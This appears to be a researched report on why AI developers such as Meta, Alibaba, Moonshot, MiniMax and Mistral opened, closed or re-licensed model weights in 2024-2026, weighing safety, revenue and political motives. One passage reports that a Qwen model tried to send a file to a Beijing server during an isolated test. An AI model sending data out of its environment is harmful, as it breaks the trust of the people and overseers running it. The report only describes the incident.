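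Meta rated the next version as more dangerous. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) kept the High rating for chemical and biological weapons and added that Meta could no longer rule out a High rating for hacking. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles but completed only 0.5% of the complex scenarios, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta again relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce the risk, this time so that it could open the API to outside developers.

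### The promise in August and the release in October

On 10 August 2026, a month after that report, Meta announced that it was returning to open weights. It published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Muse Spark's outputs, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta says Glimmer runs on "a single consumer GPU" (quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*).

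Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists test results in which Glimmer beats Google's Gemma4-31B on most tasks and roughly matches Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. For instance, Glimmer scored much higher than Qwen on one test of using outside tools but lower on command-line work. Meta took little commercial or safety risk with this release because similar models were already available.

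More importantly, Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta expected to do this within a few weeks.

Zuckerberg explained the change in an essay of about 6,500 words, *The Future is for Everyone*. He again warned against control by a few and contrasted Meta's aim of building AI for individuals with rivals' practice of selling access to closed models, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In the passages quoted by Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, he called a balance of power the foundation of safety and urged the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and instead wanted Washington to loosen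 the rules on training data, because American developers had to follow more of them than their foreign competitors.

The essay revived Zuckerberg's 2024 arguments and was also part of a political campaign. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes a "coordinated media blitz" that included his July opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and interviews with selected outlets.

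Meta took more than nine weeks to keep its promise, and in the meantime it launched a better model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How people could get it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta AI app, API preview for selected partners | Withheld |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta AI app, API for outside developers | Withheld |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Download under Apache 2.0 | Published |
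| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | API and Meta's coding product, with the Full version for subscribers only | Withheld |
| 15 October | Muse Spark 1.2, renamed Muse Spark Open | Download under the Muse Model License, or through hosting companies | Published |

The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the model Meta had promised. It has 816 billion parameters, 27 times as many as Glimmer, and can run on two linked high-end Apple desktops. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. The licence is thus less permissive than Glimmer's.

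Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and said that it had met the thresholds for release. But it published the weights before its full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". That report matters because Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the High level without safeguards three months earlier. To publish the weights of that model's successor under the April policy, Meta would have to show either that the new safeguards survive further training by an attacker or that a retrained model would not contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta did not say in its announcement which of the two it found.

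Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's flagship when the company released its weights in October. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced Wonder and Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. The same post compares Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, so 1.2 was not the newest Spark either. Meta had promised in August to open its best model. It has resumed releasing large open models, but its flagship remains closed.

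### Which explanation fits the order of events

Safety concerns explain fairly well why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April. Meta's policy gave it grounds to withhold a High-rated model, and the published ratings support what Wang said. However, Wang is not impartial, because as chief AI officer he runs the laboratory and, under the April policy, is one of two people who can approve a model for release.

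Meta's change of course in August is harder to explain this way, because its models had become more dangerous by its own measurements. A company concerned only with safety would have needed better safeguards or a new argument first. Meta did have better safeguards of one kind. In one set of attacks meant to trick the models into breaking the rules, the success rate fell from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark to 0.5% for version 1.1. But this mostly protects a hosted model, because attackers can retrain a model they download.

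Meta could also have concluded that withholding Muse Spark no longer protected anyone. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 in July, and Nolan writes that Chinese open models were getting "uncomfortably close" to the best American ones. This is probably the strongest safety argument for the reversal, but Meta did not make it when it released Muse Spark Open, and it fits badly with the company's new definition of danger. In April, when Meta withheld the weights, an open model had already matched Muse Spark on some of the biological tests.

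A revenue motive is consistent with both decisions. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument grew weaker as Meta began selling access to its models. Meta was testing an API with partners in April 2026, opened one to other developers in July, and launched Wonder at a high price in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot charged half as much for its newest model as Meta charged for Wonder. Meta would have found it hard to keep Wonder's price up if hosting companies could have offered the model too. Releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 put less revenue at risk, since customers who wanted Meta's best model would still have to pay for Wonder. Investors seem to have liked Wonder, as Meta's shares rose by about 4% on the day it came out, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

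Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which explains why it can afford to release open models but not why its release policy changed. Constellation Research argues that Meta could release open models every day without needing revenue from them, and so put pressure on companies that do need it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta's advertising business was just as strong in April, when it chose not to publish weights.

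Weak results preceded both of Meta's changes in release policy. Llama 4's poor reception in 2025 led Zuckerberg to bring in new leaders and spend billions on catching up with companies that sell closed models. By August 2026 Meta had learned that Muse Spark would not overtake them. Developers have little reason to switch to a closed model in fourth place, but a similar model with open weights could be the best open-weight model from an American company. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open in those terms. Nolan also suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors. Weak results help explain why Meta kept looking for a new strategy, but they do not alone determine whether a company opens or closes its models.

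Zuckerberg gave competition from China as a main reason in August. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek had released R1 more than a year before Meta closed Muse Spark. Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington about banning open weights were new in the summer of 2026. Meta could now offer itself as the American alternative and ask for looser rules on training data in return. Nolan thinks the strategy gave Meta "a political argument for user and government support". Zuckerberg may well have believed what he wrote about China, but it also served Meta's interests.

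Fear of copying is the least supported explanation for Meta's decision to close Muse Spark. Meta did have reason to worry, since DeepSeek had used Llama as the base for two of the smaller models it released with R1 in January 2025. But in his August essay Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and wrote that people should be able to learn from "anything you can observe". Ars Technica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying the US government for help against distillation at the time. Someone who had closed a model mainly to stop rivals from learning from it would be unlikely to defend distillation in public. Zuckerberg's position suited Meta while it was behind, because it had more to learn from its rivals' models than they had from its own. He might see things differently if Meta took the lead.

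### What changed between April and August

Meta had talked about an open version of Muse Spark since the day it launched the closed one, so the reversal was less abrupt than the headlines suggested. In August it named a specific model, gave a rough date and made openness central to its public image again.

Several conditions had changed in favour of a release. Kimi K3 had reduced the harm that another strong open model could do, and had added to American companies' embarrassment that the best open models were Chinese. The threat of an American ban on open weights had passed. Companies were also growing more worried about the cost of running AI and wanted more control over their models. Constellation Research believes this helped change Meta's mind.

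The most important change was probably that Meta was getting closer to having a better model. Wonder came out two months after the August announcement, so Meta was very likely already training it when it promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could offer to give away its flagship because it knew it would soon have a stronger model to sell. The extra safety training may explain part of the nine-week wait, and it may be a coincidence that Meta published the weights three days after launching Wonder. But because Wonder came out first, Meta never had to compete with a free copy of its own best model.

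## Alibaba's closed Qwen flagships

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud computing company, has released Qwen models with open weights since 2023, but it has nearly always kept the largest ones for its own cloud service. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published in August 2026. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. Alibaba kept publishing smaller models throughout, so any explanation must cover why it usually withheld the largest ones and why it changed course twice in 2026.

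### Which models Alibaba opened

Many Qwen names include the model's size. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. The Max models are the largest and strongest, and the Plus models come just below them. Omni models also handle sound, images and video.

| Date | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to mid-2025 | Successive generations of small and medium-sized models, up to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) |
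| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters |
| February and early March 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and a set of small Qwen3.5 models | Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of the 397B model |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview |
| May 2026 | None | Qwen3.7-Max |
| August to October 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (the text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max), Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Extra features of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
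| November 2026 | None until Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December | Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters |

Press accounts disagree about when the closures began. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had been open. But in the model card for the 3.8 release, Alibaba's Qwen team writes that a "Qwen-Max-class model" is coming to open release "for the first time", so every earlier Max model, including Qwen3.7-Max, had stayed closed.

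Other evidence on Qwen3.7-Max is consistent with the card. Alibaba (2026) did not mention weights when it announced the model on 20 May, but the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, called it proprietary. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to the model, notes that Alibaba never released an open 3.7 model of any size.

By spring 2026, Alibaba had also begun to close models below the top of its range, a bigger change than the one in September 2025. It had released the weights of Qwen3-Omni but withheld those of Qwen3.5-Omni. Its Wan video generators were open up to version 2.2 and available only through an API from version 2.5. Jordamøn reports that over 100 developers backed an unsuccessful public request for the missing Wan weights.

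The line between open and closed is also less clear than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists that model as closed, although Alibaba had published the weights of the underlying model. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max can't read images and always reasons at length before answering, while the version on Alibaba's cloud has neither limit.

### Why a cloud company gives small models away

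Alibaba makes money from open models indirectly. A start-up downloads a small Qwen model for free and builds a product on it. If the product succeeds, the start-up needs more computing power and sometimes a stronger model, and Alibaba sells both. According to Jordamøn, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu, has described on-device and cloud models as complementary for this reason. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times, and developers had made 113,000 variants.

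The largest models fit this scheme less well, because releasing their weights for free would mostly help rival cloud companies, which could host the same models at a lower price. In spring 2026 Alibaba said it would keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes".

Alibaba's spending makes the income from its largest models more important. Its cloud revenue grew by 36% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alibaba (2026), and by 45% in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reports that it grew by 53% in the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion).

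*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of Alibaba's third-quarter cloud revenue and that the cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion. But Alibaba's capital spending, mostly on computing, came to 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. The division that contains the Qwen laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion. The loss was three times as large as a year earlier, partly because the Qwen app had become more expensive to run.

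Alibaba's cloud business makes money and its laboratory loses it, so managers have a reason to ask what each free model brings in. They also had a target to meet. In May, Wu forecast that Alibaba's service selling access to models and AI applications would be earning at a rate of 30 billion yuan a year by the end of 2026, three times the rate he expected for the June quarter.

The reasons Alibaba and its staff gave publicly were narrower. Hwang, relaying a South China Morning Post report from around the start of April, writes that Alibaba Cloud justified closing Qwen3.5-Omni by citing the Omni series' low download numbers. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote on X that building the best possible flagship always came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent. Low demand might explain why Alibaba saw little benefit in publishing Omni, but it can't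 explain why it withheld Qwen3.6-Plus, a coding model that developers would have been keen to have.

### The departure of Qwen's technical lead

Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen since 2022, announced on 4 March 2026 that he was stepping down. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of the models' training, also left, and that the coding specialist Hui Binyuan had left in January. Some observers soon connected the departures with an internal argument about open models. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* lists a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money as the apparent causes of Lin's exit.

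The resignations are certain. Wu approved Lin's in an internal memo on 5 March and wrote in the same memo that Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026).

The argument about money rests on unnamed insiders. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* translates two Chinese press reports, from LatePost and 36Kr. LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had questioned whether open models were costing the company API sales, and that some executives were unhappy with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product". But LatePost thought Lin more likely left because of the reorganisation. Alibaba planned to break up his team and merge the parts with other groups, while Lin believed that the people working on different stages of training should work more closely together.

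36Kr described a staff meeting on the day of the announcement. Team members asked about the reorganisation, the role of a new colleague hired from Google DeepMind, hiring limits, and why outside customers seemed to get Alibaba's computing power more easily than the team did. Neither report describes engineers demanding that Alibaba publish its largest models. The disagreement over API income was probably real, but the evidence does not show that engineers left on principle because managers closed the models.

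The order of releases doesn't fit that explanation either. Alibaba closed Qwen3-Max while Lin was in charge and first opened a Max model five months after he left. It also closed the Wan video models, which a separate team made. These decisions seem to reflect company policy rather than one manager's choices.

### The delays of spring 2026

Other Chinese developers were also holding back weights at the time. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) lists six models or model families without published weights in early April: Qwen3.6, MiniMax's M2.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and three versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. The developers gave similar explanations, saying that the model needed more work and its weights would follow. The article suggests three possible causes: quiet guidance from regulators, a shared realisation that giving away flagships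 no longer paid, or outright coordination.

Several of the promised weights arrived soon afterwards. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 in April, according to Build Fast with AI, so its weights came no more than about four weeks after that list. By the time *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported on the May flagship, Alibaba had made two Qwen3.6 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, free to download but had kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed. It had also started charging for Qwen Code, its coding tool.

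The arrival dates of MiniMax-M2.7 and MiMo-V2-Pro are harder to establish. In any case, MiniMax did not give up open releases. In early December 2026, らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026) listed MiniMax's new 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 among open models.

Delaying an open release by a few weeks can help a developer commercially. While only the developer can run the new model, it can sign up customers without competing against other hosts, and it still gets the goodwill of an open release later. Alderson observes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba had increasingly been releasing models on its own API first, and some of them only there. A developer may also delay a release for safety, as Z.ai did in August when it held back GLM-5.3 so that partners could test it.

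On launch day, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is delaying the release of a model's weights or keeping them closed. The best clue is how specific the developer's promise is. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, it said the weights would follow the next week (Quartz, 2026), and they arrived within about ten days. In November it promised open versions of smaller Qwen4 models without giving sizes or dates, and it did not mention the weights of Qwen4-Max.

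Executives' general statements about openness are less informative. At about the time Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.1, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that the company no longer needed open source to become known abroad, and that customers who had planned to run its models themselves were moving to its API. Within weeks, it was clear that these remarks had not signaled a closure.

### Open in August, closed in November

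Safety concerns don't easily explain why Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but never those of Qwen3.7-Max, because a company that withheld models for their abilities would have opened the weaker one first. Qwen3.8-Max was far stronger in the Qwen team's own tests, solving 56.6% of one set of difficult programming tasks, compared with 21.6% for Qwen3.7-Max.

Competition is a better explanation, because Moonshot had promised open weights for the even larger Kimi K3 in July, and a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have faced a free model of similar size. With open weights, it ranked second among open models and fifth overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* describes open weights as a way to win developers and draw their work onto Alibaba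 Cloud.

Besides keeping some features for its own service, Alibaba chose a custom licence that, as Vercel notes, places a condition on model providers whose earnings exceed a set amount. The release therefore cost Alibaba less income than an unrestricted one would have.

Qwen4-Max came out on 16 November. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face the next day and no explanation in Alibaba's announcement. Alibaba released the first Qwen4 weights on 4 December, those of Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen4-Max has nearly seventy times as many parameters as that model.

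Alibaba discussed safety at the launch. Stan reports that the company had removed training data meant to make the model better at attacking computers and had added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But a developer can also take both steps before an open release. Qwen4-Max also wasn't clearly more capable than the open models already available. It scored 48.5 on a test of command-line work, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

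In October, before the launch, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. This embarrassing incident is a poor explanation for closing Qwen4-Max, because customers who worry about their data reaching China would be even less willing to send all of it to Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba also published new Qwen weights less than six weeks later.

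Alibaba might also have wanted to stop competitors from copying the model's design. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of a public architecture, whereas Qwen4-Max has a new one, and Park notes that Alibaba did not publish the detailed mathematics. However, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the small model released in December also uses the new architecture. Other developers can now study much of the design in the published files.

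The new design also made the model cheaper to run, which gives Alibaba a better commercial reason to keep the weights private. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters at a time, a quarter fewer than Qwen3.8-Max. In Alibaba's own test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba cut its input and output prices by a quarter. If it had published the weights, other cloud companies could have had the same savings and undercut Alibaba again, just as it was trying to reach its year-end sales target.

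This explanation doesn't fully account for the change, because Alibaba had the same sales target in August and Moonshot was still a strong open competitor in November. If competition made it sensible to open Qwen3.8-Max, it is not obvious why the same wasn't true of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba has not given a reason. It may have thought a cheaper model could win customers without the publicity of an open release, or it may have been disappointed by the results in August.

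### How much government pressure could explain

China's commerce ministry has held talks with Alibaba about export rules for large models, so government pressure is a plausible reason that Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed. Such pressure would also explain why Alibaba changed course after August even though its commercial position had changed little.

Other developers' releases count against a general government order to keep models this big or this capable closed. MiniMax released the weights of M4, a larger model than Qwen4-Max, two and a half weeks after Qwen4-Max came out, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under such an order, both companies would probably have withheld their weights. Officials could still have treated Alibaba differently, since it is a far bigger company with a worldwide cloud business.

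The same test applies to the spring delays. Quiet guidance from regulators might explain why several companies paused at once and used similar words, but not why Z.ai then released GLM-5.1 while Alibaba published only its smaller Qwen3.6 models. A rule about danger or exports might distinguish models by size, but it should have done so for both companies. Alibaba published the models that bring in developers and kept closed the ones it can sell.

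After the launch of Qwen4-Max, Wu told investors on 19 November that new export controls on computing power would affect the next year's products and services, and that Alibaba might reduce its long-term investment plans, according to 饶. He was talking about chips and data centres, and a shortage of those would normally make open weights more attractive, as it did for Moonshot.

Revenue explains the long-standing split between small open models and large closed ones much better than government pressure does. Alibaba had closed its Max models well before the export rules became an issue, and it closed video generators and mid-range models in the same way. The cause is less certain for Qwen4-Max. Revenue is still the likelier trigger, but a private request from Beijing would have led to much the same launch, with a closed flagship, no stated reason and a small open model a few weeks later.

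## Licences tightened while the weights stayed available

A developer can leave a model's weights on a public website and still exclude some users by changing the licence. Alibaba did this with Qwen3.8-Max, and in 2026 Moonshot, MiniMax and Meta also published large models under licences that require bigger companies to ask permission. Stability AI and Mistral had tried stricter licences two years earlier, and both partly reversed the change. Most of these terms apply to companies that could make money from the model, so they are clearer evidence than a full closure that revenue is the trigger.

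### Stability AI and the revolt over Stable Diffusion 3

The British company Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. Anyone could use the model commercially for free. The licence banned a list of harmful uses, and anyone who redistributed the model had to impose the same bans. Stability AI released the larger SDXL in July 2023 on almost the same terms.

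Stability began to tighten its terms that November, when it released a faster version, SDXL Turbo, for non-commercial use only. In December it introduced paid memberships. Individuals and companies with annual revenue below $1 million could use its newer models commercially for $20 a month, and larger companies had to negotiate a price.

Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, free only for non-commercial use. The $20 licence now limited users to 6,000 images a month. Users were angry about the terms and about the model, which often drew mangled human bodies. Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified image models, temporarily banned everything based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it feared the licence gave Stability too much control over modified versions, and even over other models trained on images made with Stable Diffusion 3.

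On 5 July Stability replaced the terms with a Community License, which removed the limit on images. Research and non-commercial use were free, and so was commercial use for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Larger companies still had to pay. Stability also admitted that the model had not met its users' expectations. In October it released Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the same terms.

Stability needed the money. The Information reported that the company took in less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, lost more than $30 million, and owed nearly $100 million to cloud companies and others. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had resigned as chief executive in March. New investors put in about $80 million in late June, less than two weeks before the company relaxed its terms, which made the change easier to afford. The company also had little choice if it wanted to keep its users. On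 1 August, former Stability researchers released a rival family of image models, FLUX.1, which included a version under Apache 2.0.

### Mistral's research licences and its return to Apache 2.0

The French company Mistral became well known in September 2023 with Mistral 7B, a small model released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company has since used nearly every kind of release.

| Date | Model | Terms |
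|---|---|---|
| September and December 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| May 2024 | Codestral, for programming | Weights for testing and research, not for use in products |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Weights for research and non-commercial use; companies need a paid licence to run it themselves |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 |
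| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| 9 December 2025 | Devstral 2, for programming | A modified MIT licence that excludes companies with revenue above $20 million a month |

Mistral had withheld the weights of its previous flagship, so the research licence for Mistral Large 2 made its flagship more available, even though the terms were stricter than those of Mistral's first models. Mistral sells models to companies that want to run them on their own machines. Under the research licence, it could let researchers study the weights for free and still charge those companies.

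In January 2025 Mistral said it would gradually stop using the research licence for its general-purpose models. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence ten days earlier, and few companies would pay to run a Mistral model if they could run a stronger one for free. Competition probably also contributed to the decision to open Mistral Large 3, although Mistral had raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and could afford to be more generous by then.

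Mistral's licensing terms continued to vary after that. The licence for Devstral 2, released a week after Large 3, bars every company above the limit from using the model, even internally. In 2026, Alderson still listed Mistral among the developers that place varying conditions on commercial use.

### The revenue gates of 2026

Moonshot's terms became stricter in two steps. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". For Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, Moonshot kept that rule, changed the required name to "Kimi K3", and added a revenue-based restriction on companies that host the model for others.

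Moonshot AI's licence for K3 sets an extra condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", not only hosting. Moonshot exempts internal use, services that only pass requests on to another host, and anyone who gets the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

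Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot seems to have wanted the limit to cover these platforms, the largest of which are the main route to business customers. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot was negotiating for a share of American cloud companies' income from K3, and that the Chinese firm Chinasoft had disclosed a similar agreement in July.

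The first prices suggest that the gate limited how far other providers undercut Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens. This is weak evidence, because K3 was expensive to run and computing power was scarce that month, which could also have kept prices up.

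MiniMax has changed its terms with almost every model. It released M1 under Apache 2.0, according to systems-analysis.ru. Users welcomed M2's MIT licence in CyborgPaloma's discussion thread *YES!!*. The thread also includes a complaint that MiniMax later changed the licence without telling anyone. M2.5 had a custom licence, dated 13 February 2026 in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5*.

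MiniMax went furthest in tightening its licence with M2.7. The weights appeared on 11 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026). The licence used the label "MIT-style" for its terms but banned commercial use without written permission. In a thread called *license*, one user asked whether the ban covered a commercial program that the model had only helped write.

After complaints, MiniMax relaxed the terms for its next model, M3. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once by email. They need written permission only if their products and services that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year. The licence also bans certain uses, including any military purpose. Several users thanked the company for listening.

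Meta set a similar threshold in its licence for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to Lambert, the licence's main terms are a separate agreement for hosting services above $20 million, a "Built with Muse" credit and a list of forbidden uses. Meta's older Llama licences required permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected a few giant competitors. The new threshold affects most serious hosting companies. Meta launched the model with seven hosting platforms, including Together AI and Groq, which are well above the limit, so they presumably had agreements in place.

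The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 affects far fewer companies, because its revenue limit is much higher.

### A hosting company just below and just above the gate

Suppose an independent company rents out access to many open-weight models. In one year it sells $19 million of access, including $3 million for the newest model. The next year its total sales reach $21 million, and the newest model still brings in $3 million.

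| | Total sales of $19 million | Total sales of $21 million |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Free; must keep the copyright notice | Needs an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| MiniMax M3, if only income from M3 counts | Free; must send a notice and display the credit | The same |
| MiniMax M3, if the whole hosting service counts as one product | Free; must send a notice and display the credit | Needs written permission |

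Under K3's licence, the company's position changes abruptly when it passes $20 million. The licence sets no price. If Moonshot asked for a fifth of the income from K3, the company would owe $600,000 a year. If Moonshot refused altogether, the company would lose $3 million in sales because its business had grown by $2 million. Muse Spark Open's licence has the same threshold and also targets hosting, so it would probably affect the company at a similar point.

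The rule on affiliates matters even more, because a start-up with $1 million in sales needs Moonshot's agreement from its first day if its parent takes in $50 million. By contrast, a company that earns $500 million a year from a coding assistant can build K3 into it without Moonshot's agreement, because its customers don't get direct access to the model. The company only has to display the name "Kimi K3", a requirement that applies because it earns more than $20 million a month.

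Moonshot charges the companies that could replace its own service and lets nearly everyone else build on the model for free. A developer worried about misuse would have no reason to divide users this way, because a small host can serve criminals as easily as a large one.

MiniMax's terms for another model, H3, are harder to interpret. According to Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, the licence for H3's weights excludes the European Union, Britain, South Korea and the United States, and the exclusion also covers the model's outputs. Customers there can still use MiniMax's API, which the company advertises as having built-in safeguards. MiniMax may fear lawsuits in those places, or it may want customers in its richest markets to buy from it directly.

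### AlphaFold 3 and Google's drug company

Google DeepMind restricted a scientific model for a similar commercial reason, and researchers objected. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in July 2021 with code under Apache 2.0. It initially limited the weights to non-commercial use but removed that limit in January 2022, which let drug companies use the model freely.

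AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it more valuable commercially. DeepMind described it in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code or the weights. Scientists could use it through a website that allowed a few predictions a day and did not let them test most potential drugs.

More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. They argued that other researchers could not check or build on the results without the code, and that the journal had broken its own rules on sharing it. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use. Academics must apply to Google for the weights, and the terms forbid them from using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a competing model.

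DeepMind had consulted more than fifty specialists about the model's risks, including biosecurity, but its managers also openly gave a commercial reason. They said they had to balance scientists' access against the business of Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, which uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs and had signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. The final terms fit this explanation well, because they allow academics access and exclude drug companies. Concern about weapons might justify checking who applies for the weights, but it does not explain refusing a reputable drug company.

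The restrictions did not keep the technology scarce for long. Within a week or so of the release, MIT researchers published Boltz-1, a similarly accurate model that companies could use freely. As with GPT-2, outsiders rebuilt the model within months.

### Why Google loosened Gemma's terms

Google moved in the other direction with Gemma, its family of small open-weight language models. The first three generations, released from February 2024, came with custom terms that allowed commercial use but banned a list of purposes. Google also reserved the right to restrict use remotely if it thought someone was breaking the rules, even though the models run on other people's computers. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has none of these restrictions.

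Google had probably lost users because of its old terms. In May 2025 Lambert warned, in a post that Willison quoted, that such licences could lead a company's IT department to refuse a model. Alibaba offered most of its small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so a cautious lawyer could easily choose one instead. Google gave up little by replacing the old terms, because it makes its money from the much stronger Gemini models, which it has always kept closed.

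DeepSeek relaxed its terms too. It published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 under a custom licence with use restrictions, then switched to the MIT licence with R1 a month later. Neither company had much to gain from restrictions, because Google wanted small models to spread and DeepSeek depended less than its competitors on selling access.

### Can a developer enforce these terms?

Open-source software licences rest mainly on copyright. In 2008 a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that someone who breaks the conditions of such a licence can infringe copyright. It is unclear whether this extends to model weights, because US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. If copyright does not cover them, the licence is at most a contract, which would bind a company that accepted the terms but perhaps not one that got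 the files from somebody else.

Neither the K3 nor the M3 licence specifies which country's law applies or gives the developer a right to inspect a company's accounts. To enforce either licence against an American company, a Chinese developer would have to find a court willing to hear the case, then prove how much the company earned.

Changing the terms of a model that people have already downloaded is harder still. Those who downloaded M2 under the MIT licence can argue that the original permission still holds, so a stricter licence is most useful to a developer when it applies to a new model.

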